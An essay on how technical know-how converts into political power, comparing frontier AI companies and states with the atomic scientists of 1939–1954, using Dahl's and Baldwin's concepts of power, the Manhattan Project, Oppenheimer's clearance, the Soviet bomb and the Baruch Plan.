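# Knowledge and political power in the development of artificial intelligence

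## What it means for know-how to become political power

A few private companies hold most of the knowledge needed to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. This is unusual for a technology on which states expect their security to depend. Adam Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that public funding drove the discoveries in nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. In AI, the US government invested roughly $3.3 billion in non-defence research in the 2025 fiscal year, while US private investment passed $109 billion in 2024. Segal adds that the companies understand what they are building better than regulators do. Do people, companies or states that hold such knowledge gain political power from it, and do they keep that power? The physicists who built the atomic bomb and the cryptographers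 of the 1970s faced the same question.

Ian Bremmer, a political analyst who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, thinks technology companies are becoming powers comparable to states. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* (2021), he wrote that a handful of very large companies had amassed enough power to take control over societies, economies and even national security from governments. He calls such a world "technopolar", on the model of "unipolar" and "bipolar". He explains in *What is a technopolar world?* that influence in this world depends more on control of data, servers and algorithms than on territory or armies, though he grants that a technopolar world has not fully arrived.

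Bremmer's chief example in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* (2025) comes from Ukraine. After the Russian invasion of 2022, Elon Musk's company SpaceX sent terminals for its Starlink satellite internet service, which kept the country online. Months later, Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone strike on Russian naval forces. By Bremmer's account, Musk refused, and even the Pentagon could not change his mind. Bremmer expects AI to widen the gap between companies and governments, because only a few companies have the data, computing power and talent to build advanced systems, and any rules a government wrote would be out of date by the time they took effect.

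Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, took the opposite side in *Foreign Policy* magazine in 2021. In an extract in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021), he argues that companies depend on rules that governments enact and enforce, such as limited liability. The Chinese firm Huawei suddenly could not get the chips it needed because a government had decided to block the sales. States also control the legitimate use of force. On this view, a state that cares enough will absorb or overrule whoever holds a strategic technology.

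Bremmer has since moved some way towards Walt. In his account of 2025, governments regain power through export bans, blacklists and industrial policy. The result is a "messy" hybrid, in which a few firms have extraordinary influence in the United States, while firms in China serve the Communist Party. He also says that AI cannot scale without state support, which is a large concession. In *Algorithmic war*, a newspaper column of June 2026, Ross Douthat leaves open whether the state or the companies will prevail. The government could nationalise the companies in all but name, or the companies could either take over the government de facto or form a symbiosis with it in which they are too big to fail. Growing state control over AI companies that stay privately owned is also called soft nationalisation.

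Perhaps the two sides have different powers in mind. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) distinguishes the formidable powers that states keep over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and AI firms from the power of a few companies to decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. This distinction seems a better starting point than asking whether states or companies are stronger, but it requires some definitions.

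### Know-how, capability and power

An engineer who worked on a new frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, knows how to prepare the data and what to do when training goes wrong, but she could not write down a good part of what she knows. Know-how is the knowledge needed to build a technology, including this kind of practical skill that is hard to put on paper. She could not build a model on that scale alone, but the company that employs her can, because it also has the computers, the money and several hundred of her colleagues. The company has technical capability, the ability to build and run the technology now.

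An official who has never trained a model may still be able to forbid the release of one. If the order holds, the official has political power, which means getting one's way in binding collective decisions, against opposition if necessary. The part about opposition comes from the sociologist Max Weber, whose definition *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) adapts to states and AI firms.

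Conversion is the step from holding know-how or capability to getting one's way politically. The engineer attempts it when she threatens to quit unless the company turns down a military contract, and the company when it refuses to supply a model on the government's terms. Not every political success of a technology company is a conversion of this kind. Bremmer reports that Musk put nearly $300 million into Donald Trump's 2024 campaign and received sweeping authority over the federal government in return. Money did most of the work there, and a fortune from oil might have done as well. (The line blurs when a company earned the money by selling AI.)

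### Resources and outcomes

Political scientists have long distinguished what an actor has from what the actor can get others to do. Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), gave the definition most later writers start from: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A policeman who diverts traffic from its usual course has power over the drivers, but a man on a street corner who "commands" them to keep to the right does not, because they would have done so anyway.

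Dahl put this into a simple measure. Let p₁ be the probability that B does a certain thing if A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does it if A does not act. The amount of A's power over B in that matter is

M = p₁ − p₂

In one of Dahl's examples, the Senate votes for a tax increase with probability 0.4 if the president appeals for it on television and 0.1 if he does not, so the appeal raises the probability by 0.3. If the two probabilities were equal, the appeal would give the president no power over the vote, however impressive he looked. The order of events also matters. Dahl imagines a corporation whose top officials comply at once with every policy the company's president announces, until an observer finds that the head of the sales department had suggested each policy to him first.

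Know-how is a base of power in Dahl's sense, a resource that an actor can draw on, like office or money. Dahl describes the base as inert. Somebody has to exploit it, usually through a threat or a promise, and the result always concerns a particular set of other people's responses, which he calls the scope.

Dahl also doubted that one can add up power across different scopes. He could get ten students to sit an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could keep about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought any answer to the question of who had more power would be arbitrary. The same difficulty affects the claim that technology companies "rival" states. Musk's refusal to provide satellite coverage over Crimea shows great power over one decision in one war, but we can infer little from it about whether he could have stopped a tax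 or an arms shipment.

David Baldwin's *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) examines cases where the side with more resources loses, which he called the paradox of unrealized power. The usual explanation is that the actor lacked the skill or will to convert its resources into power. Baldwin preferred another explanation, that the actor "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". Resources that win one kind of contest may be useless or even harmful in another. His example is a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatens the voters with nuclear attack. No political resource can be exchanged as freely as money, which can buy almost any economic good, so a list of an actor's resources predicts little unless we also know who is trying to get whom to do what.

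Whenever an AI company loses to a government, its executives may have negotiated badly, or they may have relied on their skill at building models in a dispute over export law, where that skill counts for less. Better executives would solve only the first problem.

A well-known objection to defining power by who prevails in a decision is that some actors never need to prevail, because they decide what comes up for decision or shape what others want. Baldwin replied in a later essay that this debate had little to do with Dahl's abstract concept. He may be right, but a researcher who counts only wins and losses in open disputes will still miss such cases. Susan Strange, a scholar of international political economy, called the broader phenomenon structural power, the power to set the terms on which others act. Stefano Guzzini, in *Structural power* (1993), found three meanings of the term in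 use: indirect power through institutions, power that has effects nobody intended, and impersonal power that belongs to no particular actor.

The first two are easy to picture for AI. Segal warns that companies could set technical and safety standards that pre-empt government regulation. If a legislature later wrote those standards into law, it would be acting freely, but on terms the companies had chosen. A company that releases models every few months may also leave regulators permanently behind without intending to.

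### What a state gives up when it takes control

The political scientists Andrea Johansen and Andreas Kruck use military technology to explain why states do not always overrule companies, even if they can. In *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (2025), they argue that a state that depends on private experts cannot get both maximum competence from them and maximum control over them. Control means that the experts neither slack nor develop or use the technology in ways the state does not want, such as passing it to a rival. Private experts are valuable because they work independently, so close supervision makes them less useful. The more a state relies on their unconstrained expertise, the less it controls them.

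In their theory, how tightly a government controls a technology depends on two pressures. Fast technological change makes private expertise more valuable and pushes the government towards light control, while strong rivalry with other states pushes it towards heavy control. They test this on US policy towards autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

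| Period | Technological change | Rivalry with China | Main form of state control | What disappointed the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | moderate | moderate | pooling research with private experts | programmes missed their goals |
| 2000s to mid-2010s | strong | moderate | voluntary codes and few conditions | research leadership passed to firms; weak oversight |
| mid to late 2010s | moderate | strong | building expertise inside the state | too little expertise; firms won the contest for talent |
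| early 2020s | strong | strong | binding rules, monitoring and sanctions | too early to judge |

The second period shows the trade-off most clearly. Between 2004 and 2007 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran prize contests for self-driving vehicles that proved the idea worked. Within a few years car makers and IT firms dominated the field and the state had lost its lead. The Army treated Boeing almost as a partner in Future Combat Systems, a large modernisation programme. It found that it could not oversee the work properly and eventually cancelled the programme. The Pentagon then tried to build its own expertise through a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, set up in 2018, but could not compete with private employers for staff. By the early 2020s it was spending far more on AI contractors while the government tightened the rules. The government also banned exports of AI chips to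 China despite complaints from US producers, who feared a competitive disadvantage.

The theory fits the history, but the test is weak because there is only one period for each of its four combinations of pressures. The coding is also open to dispute. Johansen and Kruck rate technological change in the later 2010s as moderate, largely because patent counts levelled off, yet the transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017. Their case against the rival explanation from party politics is more persuasive, since the George W. Bush administration's light-touch approach continued through Barack Obama's first term, and the attempt to build expertise inside the state began under Obama and peaked under Trump.

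If they are right, no settlement between a state and its private experts is stable, because every settlement leaves the state with too little competence or too little control. A company could then lose some of its political power within ten years, even if it kept all its know-how.

### What a frontier model is made from

A frontier model needs staff, data and compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. A different party controls each of these. The staff write the training programs and select the data. Large clusters of chips then process the data and gradually adjust billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. The weights make up the finished model, so anyone who has them and enough compute can run it.

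The staff control their own labour. *The Two Empires of AI*, an essay by the British politician Tugendhat and the technology executive Ahlberg, describes the people able to build such models as very few and willing to move between countries. According to Segal, China trains close to half of the world's top-tier researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented.

Companies own or rent the compute, but on terms that states can change. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing performance in clusters of graphics processors, the chips on which AI runs, and China had 15 per cent. The US government restricts who may buy the best chips. Governments can also put pressure on companies through electricity. Singh and Reuel observe that AI firms often draw on state-owned grids and that a state could cut them off or threaten to. Chesterman counts compute,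 cloud services, model development and deployment among the chokepoints of frontier AI, meaning steps in the supply chain that few can perform and others cannot avoid. He finds all of them concentrated in a small number of firms and jurisdictions.

Data is harder to own. AI companies gather much of it from the public web, and publishers have sued over the practice, including *The New York Times*, which sued OpenAI. States can limit such collection by law.

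The weights usually stay on servers the company controls, so customers can use the model without possessing it and the company can cut off their access. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, and the developer cannot take them back. A thief who copied closed weights could run the model but would still not know how to build its successor. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, though it kept controls on advanced chips. Chesterman takes this as a sign of how contingent state power is, since the government had the legal authority but its use depended on who held office.

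### Four questions for every case

Replaceability depends on whether the state, or a customer, can get the same capability from someone else. It applies to people as well as firms, and the two can differ. An engineer whom no employer could do without may work for a company that the government could drop next month. Replaceability also depends on how long it takes to find a substitute, because an army in the middle of a war may not be able to wait for one.

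Excludability is the holder's ability to keep others from using or copying what it knows, and it varies a great deal between technologies. A published mathematical method is open to every reader, while skill in running a factory may stay inside it for decades. Diffusion to other developers erodes an advantage. This differs from diffusion through an economy, in which more people and firms adopt a technology that only a few can build. A developer's lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. Some writers fear lock-in, an advantage that its holder can keep indefinitely because rivals can no longer undo it.

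*Does a state have jurisdiction over the holder?* Jurisdiction is legal authority over the people, firms and equipment that hold the know-how, and a state can have it over holders in another country. The AI company DeepMind is based in London, but Google bought it in 2014. Tugendhat and Ahlberg note that its talent works under US corporate governance and would come under US export controls in a crisis. The answer also depends on the state. Segal thinks that AI companies could cut weaker states off from models or compute in a dispute over tax or content rules, though the same companies might not have that leverage over the US government.

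When the holder of know-how and the state have the same aims, it is easy to mistake agreement for power. Suppose an AI company lobbies against a safety law and the government drops it. If the probability of the government dropping the law was 0.80 without the lobbying and 0.85 with it, the company's power by Dahl's measure is the difference, 0.05. Nobody can observe the 0.80 directly, so the best evidence comes from disputes in which the holder and the state wanted different things and one of them had to give way.

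## The scientists and the first owner of the atomic bomb, 1939–1954

For most of the Second World War, the US government and the physicists who knew how to build an atomic bomb both wanted the United States to have one before Germany did, so those years provide little evidence of how much political power the physicists had. From 1944, some of the physicists worried more about a postwar arms race and began to ask for things that the president and his advisers did not want to grant.

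### Getting the president's attention

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn found that a neutron can split a uranium atom, a process called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in New York, had thought of the chain reaction five years earlier. If each split releases neutrons that split more atoms, the energy multiplies very quickly. Szilard drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, and Albert Einstein signed it because his name carried more weight. In the *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt* (1939), Einstein recommended quick action to advance American nuclear research. The economist Alexander Sachs delivered it by hand on 11 October 1939. Roosevelt responded with a Uranium Committee and $6,000, which the Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes as modest funds.

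According to Zachary Lerangis in Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021), the committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, was a veteran official who moved slowly, and its Army member told Szilard that it took two wars to find out whether a weapon was any good. Szilard had also suggested that the government appoint a liaison to the nuclear scientists, with himself in mind, but nothing came of it.

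By the spring of 1940 the money had still not arrived, so Szilard drafted another letter for Einstein, warning the White House that without the funds Szilard would publish a paper on how a chain reaction in uranium could work. The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* calls this political blackmail. The threat was odd, because Szilard had done more than anyone to keep such results out of the journals. He and his colleague Enrico Fermi soon got their money, though only the timing suggests that the threat worked. Szilard was trying to turn his knowledge into political power, and he could do so because few people yet knew what he knew.

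The large programme began by another route, through a British committee code-named MAUD, which reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), Briggs filed the report away without showing it to his scientists, and Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist on the British project, eventually flew over to ask why nobody had replied. Oliphant told Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley about the British results, and both men pressed the case in Washington. Earlier in 1941, before the British report arrived, Lawrence had urged Vannevar Bush, the engineer who headed the government's wartime research agency, to speed up the work. Bush had answered that he was running the show, and that Lawrence could use the official procedure or stay outside it. Bush acted only when the British findings reached him officially. He then took them to Roosevelt,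 who approved a far bigger effort. The United States had spent about $15 million in the three years before it committed itself fully, and it spent $1.8 billion in the next three.

Bush also told Roosevelt that British scientists gave advice on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt did not want that in the United States. Almost four years before the government had a bomb, he limited such decisions to himself and a small group that included Bush and his deputy, the chemist James Conant, but none of the physicists working on fission. Bush then told the physicists not to discuss policy at all.

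### Bohr, Churchill and Roosevelt

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the British and American project. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory where the bomb was being developed, later described Bohr's political efforts in The New York Review of Books. Bohr expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to break down after the war and an arms race to follow. He wanted Roosevelt, or someone with Roosevelt's authority, to talk to Stalin about joint control before the bomb existed, while the offer could still seem friendly.

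Bohr was able to put his case to both Roosevelt and Churchill. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, took Bohr's ideas to Roosevelt early in 1944, and Roosevelt sent an encouraging message for Bohr to take to London. Winston Churchill kept Bohr waiting for five weeks, then gave him half an hour on 16 May. Bohr's son, who was also there, recalled that Churchill lectured them "like schoolboys" (quoted by johnw in *the thinkability of nuclear weapons 2b7*). Six days later, Bohr (1944) wrote to Churchill that physicists all over the world already knew the basic principles. In a July memorandum (reproduced by the Nuclear Museum), he argued that a "perpetual menace" to human security might outweigh any temporary advantage. Roosevelt met him for an hour and a half on 26 August, and Bohr left greatly encouraged.

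Three weeks later Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and initialled a short agreement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944). "Tube alloys" was the British code name for the project. They rejected telling the world about the bomb, and agreed that they might use it against Japan "after mature consideration". They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Oppenheimer thought they had misunderstood Bohr, who had proposed a private approach to Stalin and no public announcement. In a follow-up note, Bohr suggested that scientists who had long trusted one another could help prepare for such an approach. This may have made matters worse, since Churchill probably saw those friendships as a security risk.

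Bush, the best-connected scientific administrator in Washington, shared much of Bohr's view but had no more influence on this subject than Bohr did. Roosevelt told him about the talks afterwards, with Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, in the room, so Bush could not object freely. In a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), held by Atomic Archive, Bush admitted that he and Conant were not the president's normal advisers on international relations and that Roosevelt had never asked them to be. Two days later, in a second memorandum to Conant, also in Atomic Archive, he wrote that Roosevelt evidently hoped to hold the secret jointly with Britain and so control the peace of the world. Bush feared that this would drive Russia into a secret effort of its own and perhaps lead to a clash twenty years later. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, largely agreed but doubted that he could get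 the president's attention long enough to explain this.

### The summer of 1945

Szilard tried to reach Roosevelt again in March 1945 with a memorandum on the long-term dangers of the bomb. Roosevelt died on 12 April with Einstein's covering letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then approached the new president, Harry Truman, through acquaintances in Kansas City, and the White House sent him to James Byrnes, whom Truman was about to make Secretary of State. Szilard asked for a group of scientists to advise the Cabinet directly. Byrnes later wrote that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking" had made an unfavourable impression. He also told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars, and he thought that owning the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable" (Byers, 2002, *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*).

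By then Stimson had set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. Its members included Byrnes, Bush and Conant, and it had a scientific panel of four physicists: Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Historians believe that Truman made his decision later that day, after talking to Byrnes.

Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck and including Szilard, finished their report on 11 June. They asked the government to first demonstrate the bomb to the world in an uninhabited place. They argued that an unannounced attack would lose the United States public support and make it harder to reach an agreement on international control. Compton, who directed the laboratory, forwarded the report to Stimson with a covering memo that Byers reads as an attempt to weaken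 its effect. Compton claimed the report had failed to consider that a quick end to the war would save lives and that demonstrating the bomb in combat would help secure peace later, although by Byers's account the report covered both points. Four days later the scientific panel replied that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The panel's four physicists added that scientists had no special competence in the political and military problems the bomb raised.

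The panel got one thing it had asked for, at least on paper, which was that the government talk to its allies before using the weapon. On 21 June the Interim Committee agreed to raise the matter at the Potsdam conference. There Truman remarked to Stalin, in passing, that the United States had a powerful new weapon, and Stalin wished the Americans luck with it. Oppenheimer called this "carrying casualness rather far".

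On 17 July, the day after the first test, Szilard and 69 others on the project signed a petition to Truman. They asked him not to use the bomb until Japan had heard the full terms of surrender and refused them, and to weigh the risk of an arms race. The petition was secret, unlike AI researchers' public appeals of 2026, so the signers could not seek support outside the government. By Ord's account it never reached Truman, and General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the project, removed many of the signers. After the war Groves looked for evidence against Szilard and wrote to Lord Cherwell to ask whether Szilard had told the British anything classified. According to the Nuclear Museum, he found nothing he could use.

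By 1945 the physicists had very little left to bargain with. In 1940 the government could not have got a chain reaction without Szilard, Fermi and a few others, but now it had a working bomb, the factories to make more and several thousand scientists on the payroll. When Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 because he had concluded that Germany would not build a bomb, the work went on without him. A mass resignation in 1942 might have been a serious threat, but hardly anyone wanted one while Germany seemed to be ahead.

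### Do only the decision-makers count?

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis argue from these failures, in a report on the atomic scientists, that to affect decisions reliably "you must yourself be the decision-maker". Prestige, access, expertise and sound arguments are not enough, because the people in power can ignore someone who has all of them. Bohr, for example, was among the most famous scientists alive and met both leaders in person, and they responded by having him watched.

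The thesis is hard to dispute if the stress falls on "reliably", since anyone who has to persuade somebody else can fail. But as an explanation of 1945, it leaves out how much the scientists disagreed. In July of that year Compton had 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory polled. Of these, 15 per cent wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way would be most effective, 46 per cent preferred a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, and 26 per cent preferred a demonstration in the United States. Even Szilard had not always held the view in his petition. The Nuclear World's *Scientists and Politicians* quotes a letter he wrote to Bush in January 1944, in which he argued that governments were unlikely to accept tight control of uranium unless somebody had used powerful atomic bombs in the war. Truman took the advice of the panel of four scientists his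 government had picked, who agreed with his other advisers. Nobody can tell whether he would have listened if the panel had endorsed the Franck Report.

Bush is a harder case for the thesis. In 1940 he had no authority over weapons research, but he planned a new research agency, won support in the military and Congress, and got Roosevelt's approval in less than ten minutes. In June 1942 Roosevelt approved an all-out effort on the bomb by writing "VB OK FDR" on Bush's report, as the Nuclear Secrecy Blog shows. Lerangis himself explains in Palladium that Bush succeeded where Szilard failed because Bush knew how Washington worked, had an organisation behind him, and generally left policy to the politicians. The last reason seems the most important to me, because Bush lost his influence in September 1944, just when he wanted a different policy from the president. He had great power over how the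 United States built the bomb but very little over what the country did with it. Differences in scope like this made Dahl unwilling to add a person's power up into a single total.

The scientists did better once the question reached Congress. In October 1945 the War Department backed the May–Johnson bill, which would have given military officers a strong hand in atomic energy. Scientists from the wartime laboratories formed associations and campaigned against it in Washington, although Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence at first supported it. Szilard was among the most active opponents. Congress dropped the bill and passed Senator Brien McMahon's alternative, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put a civilian commission in charge. An angry Groves suspected that Szilard had written it. The scientists could now argue in public, and to legislators who had not yet made up their minds, two advantages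 they had lacked earlier in 1945. But Truman had also become less supportive of the May–Johnson bill, so their campaign may explain only part of the result.

Influence can also take decades. The political scientist Emanuel Adler, writing in 1992, counted Szilard among the most influential people in the intellectual development of arms control, although he never belonged to the inner circle. Szilard had warned against missile defences, because each side would answer them with more missiles, and had proposed staged cuts with separate totals for different weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972, eight years after his death. Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, however, describes how he moved into a Washington hotel in 1961 to "find a market" for his wisdom and had minimal influence on the Kennedy administration. Adler argues that Szilard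 affected the people who affected decisions. That is plausible, but many others had reached the same conclusions by 1972, so it is hard to say how much credit Szilard deserves.

### Oppenheimer loses his clearance

After the war Oppenheimer probably had more say in atomic policy than any other physicist. He chaired the committee of scientists that advised the new Atomic Energy Commission. The hydrogen bomb draws much of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be far more powerful than an atomic bomb. In October 1949 the committee advised against a crash programme to build it, but Truman went ahead in January 1950.

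In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, and a three-member board heard his case the following spring. The charges cited his communist friends and relatives of the 1930s and 1940s and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The Army had known about most of these friends and relatives when it kept him on at Los Alamos. Edward Teller, the physicist who had pushed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, testified that he would feel safer if the country's vital interests were in other hands. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. On 29 June 1954 the commission upheld the decision by four votes to one, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

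Oppenheimer knew as much physics on 30 June 1954 as before, but the government had withdrawn his access to the secret documents and committees on which his influence depended. It did so under the Atomic Energy Act, the law the scientists had campaigned for, which required an inquiry into the "character, associations, and loyalty" of anyone with access to atomic secrets. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the US Energy Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision because the process had been flawed.

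### How long the monopoly lasted

The US government had won the contest with its own scientists, and for the moment it had a weapon that no other country could build. In a September 1944 paper for Stimson, Bush and Conant estimated that any nation with good scientific resources could reach the American position in three or four years. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need as many as twenty. In June 1945 the president of Du Pont, which had built the plutonium plant, told the Interim Committee that the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a similar one, even with the plans.

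The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. The Central Intelligence Agency had estimated mid-1953 as the most probable date, and it repeated that estimate three weeks after the explosion, before analysts had worked out what they were detecting. In a dissertation on atomic intelligence, Houghton concludes that the American effort against the Soviet Union failed completely at collecting, analysing and passing on information, whereas the wartime effort against Germany had succeeded.

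Groves had relied partly on a shortage of uranium to slow the Soviets. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore. But low-grade ore is common, and the Soviets took a stock of uranium from defeated Germany that, according to the head of their programme, brought their first reactor forward by about a year. Groves also had a low opinion of Soviet industry.

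Spies supplied the most detailed help. In March 1943 Soviet agents learned that reactors would make plutonium, a second material for bombs that chemists could separate far more cheaply than the rare form of uranium. The main source for the bomb's design was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team. In 1945 he passed on a very detailed description of the plutonium implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of the metal until a runaway chain reaction starts. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, gave away other parts of the design. The Soviet programme's files eventually held some 10,000 typed pages of this material. Few of the spies did it for money, and Soviet recruiters found that appeals to the good of the world worked better.

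The US government itself published a good deal about the bomb. Groves knew that thousands of scientists would soon go home and talk, so he commissioned an official history to set limits on what they could discuss. The Smyth Report came out on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It covered reactors, plutonium and the separation of uranium, but left out implosion. Canales notes that it became a bestseller and appeared in more than three dozen languages. For the Soviets, it mostly confirmed what their spies had told them. Groves's staff had overlooked a sentence on how waste products can poison a reactor, and they cut it from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem mattered.

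Soviet physicists also knew a good deal already. Lev Landau had the idea of the chain reaction in 1934, a year after Szilard. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that well-known names had vanished from American journals and guessed why. They worked out without help that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, which the American team had missed for two years until the British pointed it out. But until August 1945 they could not be certain that the enormous expense would pay off. The bombing of Hiroshima made them certain, and no secrecy rule could have prevented that once Truman had decided to use the weapon.

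Ord reports the usual estimate that spying saved the Soviets one to two years. If that is right, perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly from four years to five or six, which is still much closer to Bush and Conant's figure than to Groves's. The American lead in hydrogen bombs was shorter. The United States tested one in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a weapon that used some fusion in 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in 1955.

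### Britain is shut out

Britain had helped to found the project. *The Bomb and the Special Relationship* (Kimball, 2013) traces the MAUD report to a secret paper by two refugee physicists in England. Without that report, the American effort might have stayed stalled under Briggs for longer. British scientists moved to American laboratories under wartime agreements, and at Hyde Park Roosevelt promised full collaboration after the defeat of Japan "unless and until terminated by joint agreement".

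After Roosevelt's death, American officials could not find an authenticated copy of the promise. Stimson had to ask London for one, and Churchill sent a photograph, according to a note to Churchill's letter in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. Congress did not know about the agreement when it passed the Atomic Energy Act (commonly called the McMahon Act in Britain), which barred the commission from sharing information on bombs and bomb materials with any foreign country. McMahon reportedly told Churchill years later that he would not have pressed for the ban if he had known. The promise was an understanding between Roosevelt and Churchill that had never bound Congress, and by the time the act passed, Roosevelt was dead and Churchill was out of office.

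After the United States closed its files to the British, Britain could still use what its scientists had learned. In January 1947 the British government decided to build a bomb, and William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led its design. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, had argued for the bomb, saying he did not want an American Secretary of State to talk to any successor of his as Byrnes had just talked to him. Britain tested its bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952.

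British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, yet Britain finished its own atomic bomb three years after the Soviet Union. The British had more first-hand know-how than the Soviets but were slower because they had a poorer economy and less political urgency. Having the bomb restored Britain's standing in Washington. In 1958, a year after Britain tested a hydrogen bomb, Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act and the two countries resumed close nuclear cooperation. American alarm at the Soviet satellite Sputnik also helped bring this about.

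### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States made a conditional offer to give up its atomic monopoly. Byrnes had asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a system of international control, and Acheson turned to a panel led by David Lilienthal. Oppenheimer did much of the panel's technical thinking. The panel doubted that inspectors could police rival national programmes. It proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and run the dangerous plants, so that if any country seized a plant, the others would have clear warning.

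Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added swift punishment for violators, which the great powers could not veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which all countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks, and then discuss controls. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviets could block it in the Security Council.

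The order of steps was an obstacle because each plan required the other side to trust its rival while it was most vulnerable. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviets to admit foreign inspectors and stop their own programme while the Americans still had the bomb. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm with no way to check what went on inside a closed country. The proposed loss of the veto was a further obstacle for Moscow, which expected to be outvoted. Stalin had also made his own bomb project an emergency priority within weeks of Hiroshima, and the United States kept testing bombs in the Pacific during the talks.

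Bohr had foreseen some of this in March 1945, when he warned that an offer made after one side had pulled far ahead might look like an attempt at coercion. An earlier approach to Stalin might still have failed, since his spies had already told him about the project and he had strong reasons to want his own bomb. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), conclude that better policymaking in Washington would probably not have produced an agreement in 1945 or 1946.

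### Whether the bomb helped the United States get its way

Byrnes had the first chance to see whether the bomb made the Russians more manageable. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, jokingly asked whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and conceded nothing important. When Byrnes went to Moscow that December to propose talks on atomic energy, he feared the Soviets would ask him how to make a bomb. But they were, in Oppenheimer's words, "much less eager to talk about it than he was".

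The monopoly did not stop communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June Stalin blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin, and Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber used on Hiroshima, to Britain. They carried no atomic bombs, and the blockade lasted until May 1949, by which time a huge airlift had made it pointless. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and using even one in a dispute over road access to Berlin would have been grossly disproportionate. The United States was in a similar position to Baldwin's bridge player at the poker table, although Stalin never tried to take the city by force, perhaps partly because of the bomb.

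Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested the general point in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013). They distinguished deterrence, which means stopping another state from acting, from compellence, which means making it give something up or change course. They studied just over 200 compellent threats of force made from 1918 to 2001. States with nuclear weapons got what they demanded about 20 per cent of the time, and states without them about 32 per cent. After allowing for other differences between the cases, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that nuclear weapons helped. They argue that a compellent threat works best if the state making it could seize what it wants, or could carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are bad for taking territory intact, and a state that used one to win a minor dispute would suffer enormous political damage.

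Matthew Kroenig reached a different result in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), published in the same journal issue. He treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks, in which the side with the larger arsenal can hold out longer because it would suffer less in a war. He studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and counted each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, which gave him 52 observations. The state with more warheads achieved its main aims a little over half the time, and the state with fewer did so about one time in seven.

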